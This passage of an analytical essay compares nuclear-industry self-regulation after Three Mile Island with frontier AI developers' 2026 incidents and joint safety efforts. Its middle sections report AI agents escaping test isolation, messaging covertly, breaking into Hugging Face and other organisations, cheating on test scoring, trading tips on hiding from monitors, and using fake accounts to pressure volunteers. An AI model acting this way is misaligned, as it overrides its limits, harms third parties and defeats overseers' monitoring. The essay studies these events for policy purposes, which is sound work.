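The people responsible for checking the plant missed the danger too. The NRC had let FirstEnergy postpone a shutdown that was needed to inspect tubes for cracks, and cracked tubes turned out to be the source of the leak. In April 2002 the NRC reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island. On the same day it announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's best-performing plants, according to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016). A task force described in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* concluded that the damage was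 preventable and that the owner, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

INPO exists largely to make plants learn from one another's experience, so the finding reflects badly on it. That November, someone leaked INPO's confidential report on Davis-Besse to the New York Times. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer 2002), INPO concluded in the report that the damage came from putting production ahead of safety, and warned that other plants might have the same problem.

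Davis-Besse is good evidence that full membership of INPO did not prevent a dangerous lapse at one plant. The lapse looks like forgetting, because it came 23 years after the accident that had made safety the priority, but it is weak evidence that the whole industry was losing interest in safety. The industry's unplanned shutdowns kept falling until at least 2007, and they should have risen if fading memory had been the main influence on safety. The task force also knew of only two similar cases, both in 1987, so the industry had little experience of this particular fault to remember.

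The response was also much stronger than after the near misses of the 1970s. FirstEnergy agreed to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the lid and changed how its staff treated safety, and the NRC fined it more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, including a group on working other plants' experience into training, and senior managers accepted all but two. By 2002 the industry had an inspector and a much stronger regulator, so a serious response no longer required a meltdown.

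### Reactor companies that never shared the accident

Utilities built all of America's existing nuclear plants, and the utilities of 1979 all suffered because of the accident at Three Mile Island. But many of the next builders are start-ups. Oklo, for example, plans to build, own and run small reactors for data centres and industrial customers, according to Breakthrough Journal's *The New Nuclear Story* (2026).

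Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that several start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in an Energy Department programme to get new reactors running quickly, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but would not commit to it. The other four did not say whether they would join.

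Aalo's adviser, Jimmy Glotfelty, said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. He also said adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors needed careful thought. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said start-ups are trying to make money, so they question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profits. Newcomers have not seen INPO make a plant more reliable, and are more likely to regard it as red tape.

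Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president, replied partly with the old argument that an accident at one company threatens them all. He told ANS in January that trouble at any plant, including a newcomer's, "creates challenges for the entire industry". He also argues that INPO saves its members money, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

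The financial argument for self-regulation can convince people who don't remember Three Mile Island. But unplanned shutdowns cost utilities money before 1979 too, and utilities did not create a body like INPO to avoid them. The savings may also be smaller for a very small reactor, which has less output to lose.

Place accepts that INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and he has invited newcomers onto a committee that will help decide how INPO works with them. In April INPO's supplier programme had 11 members, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. In July TerraPower, which is building a plant in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. TerraPower expects to finish the plant in 2030 (*CEO Statement*, 2026), so it joined about four years before it will have an operating plant for INPO to inspect.

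The start-ups' reluctance is therefore weak evidence that INPO is in decline. Many have no plant yet, so a better test will be whether they join before they sell power. That test is getting closer. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five reactor designs achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction between June and early November. Nuclear News' *New Reactors* (2026) reports that Valar Atomics, one of the companies that did not respond to Camacho, plans 456 reactors on one site in Utah.

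Government oversight is shrinking at the same time. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. The head of the industry's trade association said in May that routine inspections would fall by 40 percent, according to POWER Magazine's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). Fewer inspections may be reasonable for an experienced utility that belongs to INPO, but they are much harder to defend for a newcomer that doesn't. INPO's warnings at Peach Bottom also achieved little until the NRC had shut the plant.

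### How the Navy keeps the Thresher in mind

The US Navy has deliberately tried to keep its people from forgetting the loss of the nuclear submarine Thresher. It sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-diving test off New England, and all 129 people aboard died. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks quickly enough to surface.

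That December the Navy began a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers a narrow set of parts, mainly the hull and the systems that keep water out or bring the submarine back up. Builders must keep written proof that each part is made of the right material and passed its tests, and auditors check the records. A manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement on their own.

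People who work on the programme also take yearly training that covers the loss of the Thresher, so that those born decades later know why the paperwork matters. The Navy's reactor programme uses other organisations' accidents in the same way. By 2003 it had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people, according to the board that investigated the loss of Columbia.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better technology must explain part of the decline, and nobody can separate the effect of SUBSAFE's training from that of its audits.

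The programme still needed upkeep despite the training. In 1984 the Navy reviewed the whole programme to check whether discipline had slipped, and a year later it created a separate office to strengthen compliance. Even so, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified test results for steel used in Navy submarines from 1985 to 2017 before the system of written proof exposed her. The Navy also has an advantage over INPO because it can order people to take part.

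### What can replace memory

Insurance affects managers who have forgotten an accident as much as those who remember it, because the premium is due every year. Camacho notes that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. This pressure could persuade start-ups to join INPO even if they are unmoved by the story of Three Mile Island. But insurers can also become complacent after years without an accident, especially if they are competing for customers.

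A law stays in force until someone repeals it, so brokers must belong to FINRA even if they know little about the 1929 crash. But officials can also forget the disaster, or decide that a long safe period justifies fewer inspections. If they relax oversight because an industry's own body is doing well, they may remove one of the reasons for its success.

Permanent staff can work on safety while an industry's executives are thinking about sales. These staff need secure funding, as the dismissal of the federal cyber review board showed. They can also tighten a programme long after its founding disaster, so rules do not always loosen with time. The chemical industry, for example, approved compulsory outside audits for Responsible Care 18 years after Bhopal.

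Training about past accidents is the cheapest of these measures and probably the weakest without the others, because it reminds people of a danger but doesn't penalise them for ignoring it. It is useful because it explains rules that might otherwise look pointless. No study appears to have compared these measures, so this ranking is a judgment from a few cases.

### An industry with a short memory

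Nobody has measured how quickly AI developers forget, so anything we conclude about them from nuclear power or drug companies is inference. Most of the causes of forgetting that Haunschild and her colleagues list are familiar in AI, including staff turnover, reorganisation and pressure from investors. An engineer who dealt with a serious incident may work for a competitor a year later. That could spread the lesson to another company, but the first company may lose it unless someone has written it down.

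AI developers replace their models within months, whereas a nuclear utility may run the same reactor for 40 years. A lesson about one model's weaknesses may be useless for its successor. Lessons about how to isolate a test environment, or who can stop a training run, should last longer. Frequent new models also give developers many chances to find small failures, so an AI industry that studied its near misses would depend less on the memory of one disaster.

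New entrants are probably the harder problem. If an incident frightened today's developers into founding a strict body, a company that started three years later would not have felt that fear and might see the body as a way for established firms to slow it down. The reactor start-ups suggest that some newcomers would wait to see what the government required. Making membership a condition of something they need before their first release, such as insurance or computing power, would help.

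Companies can also abandon commitments for reasons other than forgetting a disaster. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two and a half years after making it, and no founding disaster had prompted the pledge. Yearly training about an old accident would not have reduced what the company stood to lose by pausing alone.

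## Whether frontier AI has already had its defining accident

In 2026, AI developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems, criminals used AI to speed up their attacks, and several prominent people called the year a turning point. To judge whether any of these events could lead AI developers to regulate themselves effectively, as Three Mile Island led the nuclear power industry to do, we first need to know why that accident had this effect.

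### What made Three Mile Island a defining accident

Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry without causing mass death. In autumn 1979, Time wrote that the radiation might turn out to be harmless, but that the industry's future looked as uncertain as ever. Four other features of the accident seem to have mattered.

1. A named firm at fault: the federal regulator proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, $155,000, the most the law allowed, as Time reported.
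2. Wide publicity: an official inquiry that Devanney quotes, the Rogovin Report, thought the "glare of media spotlights" might be the best insurance against a repeat.
3. Losses for the whole industry: public support for nuclear power fell, and every utility faced a stricter regulator, however careful it had been.
4. A cause that others recognised in themselves: the presidential commission blamed people more than equipment, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The Kemeny Commission also applied its criticism to the whole industry, to the extent that the companies it had examined were typical.

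Even then, according to Time, the regulator warned that the accident had not yet convinced everyone in nuclear power that accidents could happen.

These features come from one accident, so they are only a guide, but they fit two other cases. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse began with the same fault as Three Mile Island but changed little. It got little publicity and cost other utilities nothing. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage had a named culprit and worldwide publicity, but a competitor's shares rose that day.

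The list leaves out whether strict self-regulation followed, because including it would make the link between accidents and self-regulation true by definition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the next six days they also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

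Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026).

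The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the answer by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring system to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

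OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack. It was monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. OpenAI made these estimates itself, knowing what to look for. But they suggest that the company had left out precautions it knew how to take, much as the nuclear utilities had neglected training.

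A named firm was therefore at fault for the attack. The attack was also widely publicized, though part of the attention came later and for another reason. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) described the hack and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as together capturing public attention in September. Nobody had to leave home because of the attack, and there was no damaged building to film.

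The clearest difference between the Hugging Face breach and a founding disaster is that the breach did not cause losses across the whole industry. OpenAI itself lost a good deal, since it paused some training and moved staff to security work. Even Hugging Face was forgiving. It reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack also did not prevent Nvidia from buying Hugging Face in September.

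Shares in AI companies and chipmakers did fall sharply in October, but the attack probably wasn't the cause. It had happened about three months earlier, and NDTV's *"Shouldn't Accept": Nvidia CEO Disagrees With OpenAI CEO On AI Incidents* links the fall to fears that spending on AI was unsustainable at a time of higher borrowing costs.

### The same fault at other developers

The attack better meets the criterion of having a cause that others recognise, because OpenAI's competitors had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during incorrectly set up tests, some of them as early as April. An AFP report carried in Mediafax's *Șeful Nvidia spune că liderii din industria inteligenței artificiale trebuie să fie* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies whose AI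 programs had escaped controlled environments and hacked other organisations. According to The Decoder, METR has counted 44 incidents of agents misbehaving across the same four companies.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an incident in July while testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. After an agent failed to solve a task within the rules, it tried to get harmful code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the volunteers who ran it. They refused, and the institute said no real-world harm resulted, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*.

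OpenAI's agents also turned up in places where the company had not reported them. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, where the agents exchanged tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted directions to a backup. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported similar activity on a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki and several text-sharing sites. The most embarrassing case for OpenAI was probably the June break-in to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, because the government did not learn of it until September.

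TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". That total includes more than break-ins. OpenAI said that in some cases models had merely used the internet in unintended ways or had lacked ideal restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, so the number could rise. The attack on Hugging Face remained the most serious case it had found.

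Later disclosures have mostly described smaller events. In October Anthropic confirmed that a Claude model working on a statistics project had taken vote totals from a public data site in the US state of Georgia without being asked to. It did not access any individual voter's records. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*.

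After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, other utilities had to infer that the same thing could happen at their own plants. By October 2026, four AI developers had each seen the same kind of failure in their own tests. This makes a common cause easier to establish for AI than it was for nuclear power. It also leaves worried customers with no obviously safer developer to switch to, so any loss of trust should affect them all.

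But other companies with the same fault may not admit it. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks would "require the attention of the whole industry", but a company that has just caused an accident has good reason to call it a shared problem. Its rivals can say that their own agents did less damage.

### Criminals with AI tools

Cyberattacks by people, some of whom used AI, also surged in late 2026. Security experts call the surge "Black October". European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Attackers soon exploited the flaws. On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

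*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, insure against them or sell related technology. Most reported large increases in attacks in October, many between 30 and 100 percent. Sygnia, an Israeli company, said attacks had tripled from a year earlier and that it turned away as many victims in one day as in the first half of the year. Cisco's incidents were more than double its average for 2026.

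Other companies saw much smaller increases or none. Sophos and Huntress had no increase compared with October 2025, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours. Rapid7's total number of incidents rose by 41 percent, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Christiaan Beek, one of its vice-presidents, said he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Among the seven companies that gave a clear comparison with the same month a year earlier, the median increase was 41 percent, which is serious but far below Sygnia's tripling.

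Some of the larger figures may also exaggerate the rise. A victim whom one company turns away will call another, so requests for help can grow faster than attacks. And all these companies sell protection against attacks or help after them, so they benefit from alarm.

It is even harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use between January and 17 November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80. The database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from journalists and security companies paying more attention. But more attention alone would not easily explain why the share of attacks that AI partly carried out rose from about 16% to 45%.

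Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) explains.

The November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, shows how uncertain AI's role in an attack can be. The department detected the attack on the night of 26 November and took some services offline. *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that payments continued and that the department found no evidence that personal data had leaked. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed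 and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators had not finished, and the government had identified neither the attackers nor the tools.

None of this is likely to lead AI developers to police one another, because the criminals take most of the blame and often nobody knows whose model they used. Only 119 of the 289 reports in the database since 2023 name a model. Developers can also blame each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rival open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports such models. A surge in criminal attacks could therefore divide the industry between companies that release their models and companies that keep them private.

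### How the events score

| | Named firm at fault | Wide publicity | Losses for the whole industry | Cause others recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not everyone |
| **Hugging Face attack** | Yes, OpenAI | Yes | No clear sign | Yes, in part |
| **Test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta** | Yes | Some | No clear sign | Yes |
| **Australian portal and OpenAI's 100 or more notices** | Yes, OpenAI | Some | No clear sign | Probably |
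| **Black October** | No AI developer | Yes | Victims lost, not developers | Not as developers' own fault |
| **Department for Work and Pensions** | Attacker unknown | Yes, in Britain | No clear sign | Unknown |

These scores are judgments, but the gap in the industry-losses column is hard to dispute. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to Three Mile Island, and it would have come closer if customers had cancelled contracts with every developer or if insurers had stopped covering all of them.

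OpenAI's pauses and the public calls for a slowdown were arguably losses too, since OpenAI lost time because of them. But a company can end a pause it chose, while the utilities of 1979 could not regain the public's trust just by deciding to.

### A turning point or an engineering problem

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who has warned of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said they had so far been confined to computer systems but could easily happen in financial markets.

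On 30 November, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point", by which he meant AI systems that could build their successors without human control. He cited the attack on the benefits department as a reason to strengthen Britain's defences, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His warning was mainly a forecast, although the attack probably made people more willing to listen.

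Huang rejects the alarm and the calls for a slowdown. He said that better containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far, and that AI was "completely in our control", according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. He also said that people who expect AI to end civilisation should stop working on it. Developers would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown, and in September the company unveiled a product for containing agents, so Huang has commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown and to recommend better containment.

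Huang may still be right that the incidents were preventable, and OpenAI's own estimates largely support him, but a preventable accident can also be a defining one. The Kemeny Commission thought that better training and management could prevent another Three Mile Island, and INPO exists to make sure that utilities provide them. If better containment would prevent further AI incidents, developers have good reason to inspect one another's containment. Altman told Vanity Fair that society might have to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, while Huang said he would accept none.

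Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to talk of "rogue" agents and lost control. She thinks it mistakes a badly designed reward, on a task the company had set, for autonomy, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The security consultant Joseph Steinberg thinks companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks somebody. Both reject the idea that the AI acted on its own, but their arguments make the attack more like Three Mile Island, because both put the fault on the company.

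Even some of the people most alarmed by the attack did not treat it as a disaster. One expert asked in July what more evidence of catastrophic risk anyone could need "absent a significant real-world incident", in effect conceding that the attack was not such an incident. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* examines how far the incidents support the stronger claim that people may lose control of advanced AI. The incidents show that agents can get round particular restrictions while pursuing a test score. They are weaker evidence about systems trying to escape human control for good, because these agents were mostly trying to pass the test.

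### Why a near miss can make people bolder

The industry may treat the attack as a warning and become more careful, or it may conclude that its systems can fail without doing much harm. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which volunteers directed a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a dust storm was forecast. Those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on than those who had not, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage. Knowing about these near misses seems to have made the odds feel less dangerous.

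A near miss doesn't always make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions if they saw the event as a disaster that almost happened, but fewer if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen.

OpenAI had its own near misses before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, closed some weaknesses and resumed the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

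OpenAI's account suggests that this happened because information did not reach its leaders, although it looks like the behaviour of the volunteers who drove on. The leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so having survived it could not have reassured them. Similarly, before Three Mile Island, news of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse never reached the operators who needed it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise concerns and who can stop a test.

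The experiments are more relevant to what happens next. Each harmless incident makes developers more likely to feel that they can cope, and by December there had been dozens. Calling the attack a "warning shot" encourages people to see it as a disaster that almost happened, which should make them more careful, while repeating that no customer lost any data should make them less careful. However, the experiments tested individuals who had little at stake, and a company with lawyers, regulators and a security team may react differently.

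### Signs that an event has become defining

Stricter self-regulation can't be our evidence that a defining accident has happened, so we need signs that an accident has hurt the whole industry and changed how its members see themselves. The clearest signs would be financial. Researchers could measure how far other AI companies' share prices moved in the days after one developer's accident, as Barnett and King did for chemical firms, though Google's and Meta's other businesses would make a small effect hard to detect. A simpler sign would be insurers becoming wary of every developer, including those with good records, as they did of chemical companies after Bhopal.

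Customers' decisions would be just as informative. If customers leave the company at fault for its competitors, those competitors gain from the accident and have little reason to help prevent another. If customers stop using AI agents, every developer loses business. Pollsters could look for the same pattern by asking people about each company separately and checking whether trust in all of them fell together.

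Executives would also talk differently. In 1979 the head of a Michigan utility said that nuclear power was on trial for its life because of an accident at another company's plant. An equivalent today would be the head of Google or Meta saying that a failure at OpenAI could end their own business, and inviting outsiders to look for the same weaknesses in their systems.

The criminal attacks could become frontier AI's defining accident if investigators traced a large theft to one developer's model and found that its safeguards had failed in a way that other developers' safeguards would also have failed. The inquiry into the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions might find this, but it might equally find that AI played little part.

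The attack on Hugging Face could still prove to be frontier AI's defining accident, because an accident's effects on an industry can be delayed. After Bhopal, investors punished chemical companies more heavily for later accidents at their competitors. A similar change in AI would show up if customers and investors turned against all AI developers the next time another one had a serious failure.

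## What AI developers have done together, 2023 to 2026

AI developers began making joint safety promises in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By early December 2026 they had a forum for sharing research and warnings, two agreements with the White House and a plan for a standards body. They still had no joint body that inspected them or penalized them for breaking their promises.

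### The first promises

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated content. No disaster had prompted the commitments. ChatGPT had been available for less than eight months, and governments were deciding how to regulate it. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until a law covered much the same issues. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

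The commitments did not provide for an inspector, so researchers checked them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

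A low score may mean only that a company did not disclose what it did, and companies have good reason not to publish their security measures. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for research and good practice in AI safety. One of the eight commitments had been to create or join such a group, so the government was partly responsible for the forum's creation. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was still the only major frontier developer that did not belong, according to TechCentral.

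The members and some philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 the members agreed to warn one another about weaknesses in their models and about people trying to misuse them. Like the information-sharing centres in cybersecurity, the forum does not check whether a company has acted on a warning.

In November 2026, the forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Two scores measure severity, based on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two measure how easy it is to find and to use. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but a jailbreak that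 gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating, however easy it is to find or use. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

A common scale is useful groundwork because inspectors can't compare companies that all measure danger differently. The lack of a settled measure is one reason FINRA would be hard to copy for AI. But a rating only helps a company decide what to fix first.

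### A proposal made before the attack was public

Demis Hassabis published the best-known proposal for AI self-regulation, a plan for a FINRA-style standards body, on 14 July 2026. The best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, can't have prompted it. The break-in had ended only the day before, the public did not yet know about it, and OpenAI did not admit its part until a week later.

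A clash with the government is a more likely influence on Hassabis's plan. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was minor and that weaker rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol. TechCentral presents the plan as the industry's attempt to prevent a repeat. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hassabis had already spent months describing the idea to officials and other developers.

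Hassabis wanted the United States to create the standards body and the industry to pay for most of it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and agents' attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that the body would update them every quarter. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on the board. If the tests proved reliable, a model would eventually have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

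Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan. Amodei agreed that the federal government should oversee developers, but in June he had called for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

Hassabis thought developers would join partly for prestige, because the body would test only the most capable models, which would mark their makers as important. But the prestige would come from having a powerful model rather than a safe one, so it could attract careless developers as much as careful ones, the way Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted that voluntary review would be enough. He pointed out that international bodies setting rules for banks had worked because breaking the rules carried real penalties.

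Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the more basic objection that Hassabis had proposed a body to find out whether models were dangerous but had not said what to do once they were (quoted by thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). The power to coordinate a slowdown partly answers this, but developers would still have to agree on when to use it. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body could make Chinese developers submit their models.

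In June, the federal government showed that it could force a model off the market, as the NRC had forced Peach Bottom to close. But a threat of closure makes self-regulation work only if companies know how to avoid it. A nuclear utility that satisfied INPO could expect less trouble from the NRC. Lutnick's order relied on an export law, and there was no published safety standard, so no industry body could have promised its members that passing its tests would protect them. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could now use such orders against any developer that became "inconvenient".

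### Employees, Amodei and the embedded evaluators

By September the argument had moved from testing models to slowing their development. Employees of AI developers addressed this in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter does not bind any company. Developers can replace the few researchers who have left on their own, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, but if enough researchers acted together, they could put the kind of pressure on developers that surgeons once put on hospitals.

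Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment. Musk and Hassabis also supported the call for a slower pace, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

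An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can see its systems while the company is building them. At Peach Bottom, for example, engineers who worked alongside the operators knew about the sleeping on duty that INPO and the NRC's inspectors had missed. But this made a difference only when the engineers told a regulator that could close the plant.

So the pledges are most useful if evaluators can report to outsiders without the company's permission and the company can't replace evaluators it dislikes. Developers still largely control what outside evaluators may examine.

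### The plan for SAFA

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Nine days later the proposed body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target of opening by the end of the year or early in 2027.

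SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The organizers had considered several well-known people for chief executive. They had not set out what SAFA could do to a developer that failed a test or hid an incident.

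The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but gave that up when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. SAFA as planned therefore copies FINRA without the two features that did most to make FINRA strong, compulsory membership and oversight by a government commission. It would be more independent of politicians than the body Hassabis proposed, but less independent of the developers. Hassabis had expected the industry to pay most of the costs of his proposed body, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. A body without government backing would presumably rely on developers even more, and a large developer could weaken it by withholding money.

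SAFA did not appear to have opened by early December 2026, though the organizers' timetable for launching it had not yet run out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes four layers of oversight, and the dates that the companies and officials agreed on in early December clarify what those layers involve.

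1. Internal controls: each company will monitor its models in critical areas, including whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways. It will announce how by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.
2. An internal team: each company will assign its own staff to monitor model safety by 31 December.
3. An outside auditor: each company will also hire one by 31 December.
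4. A board committee: each company will aim to have independent directors meet by 31 January to review whether it has kept to the accord.

The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these dates. They improve on the 2023 commitments, which set no date for most of their promises and did not require an auditor. The first item also directly addresses what went wrong in July.

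Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. Assessors whom shops pay to check their card security have the same incentive. The accord also does not make developers accountable to one another, which may be why Meta could sign it even though Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety.

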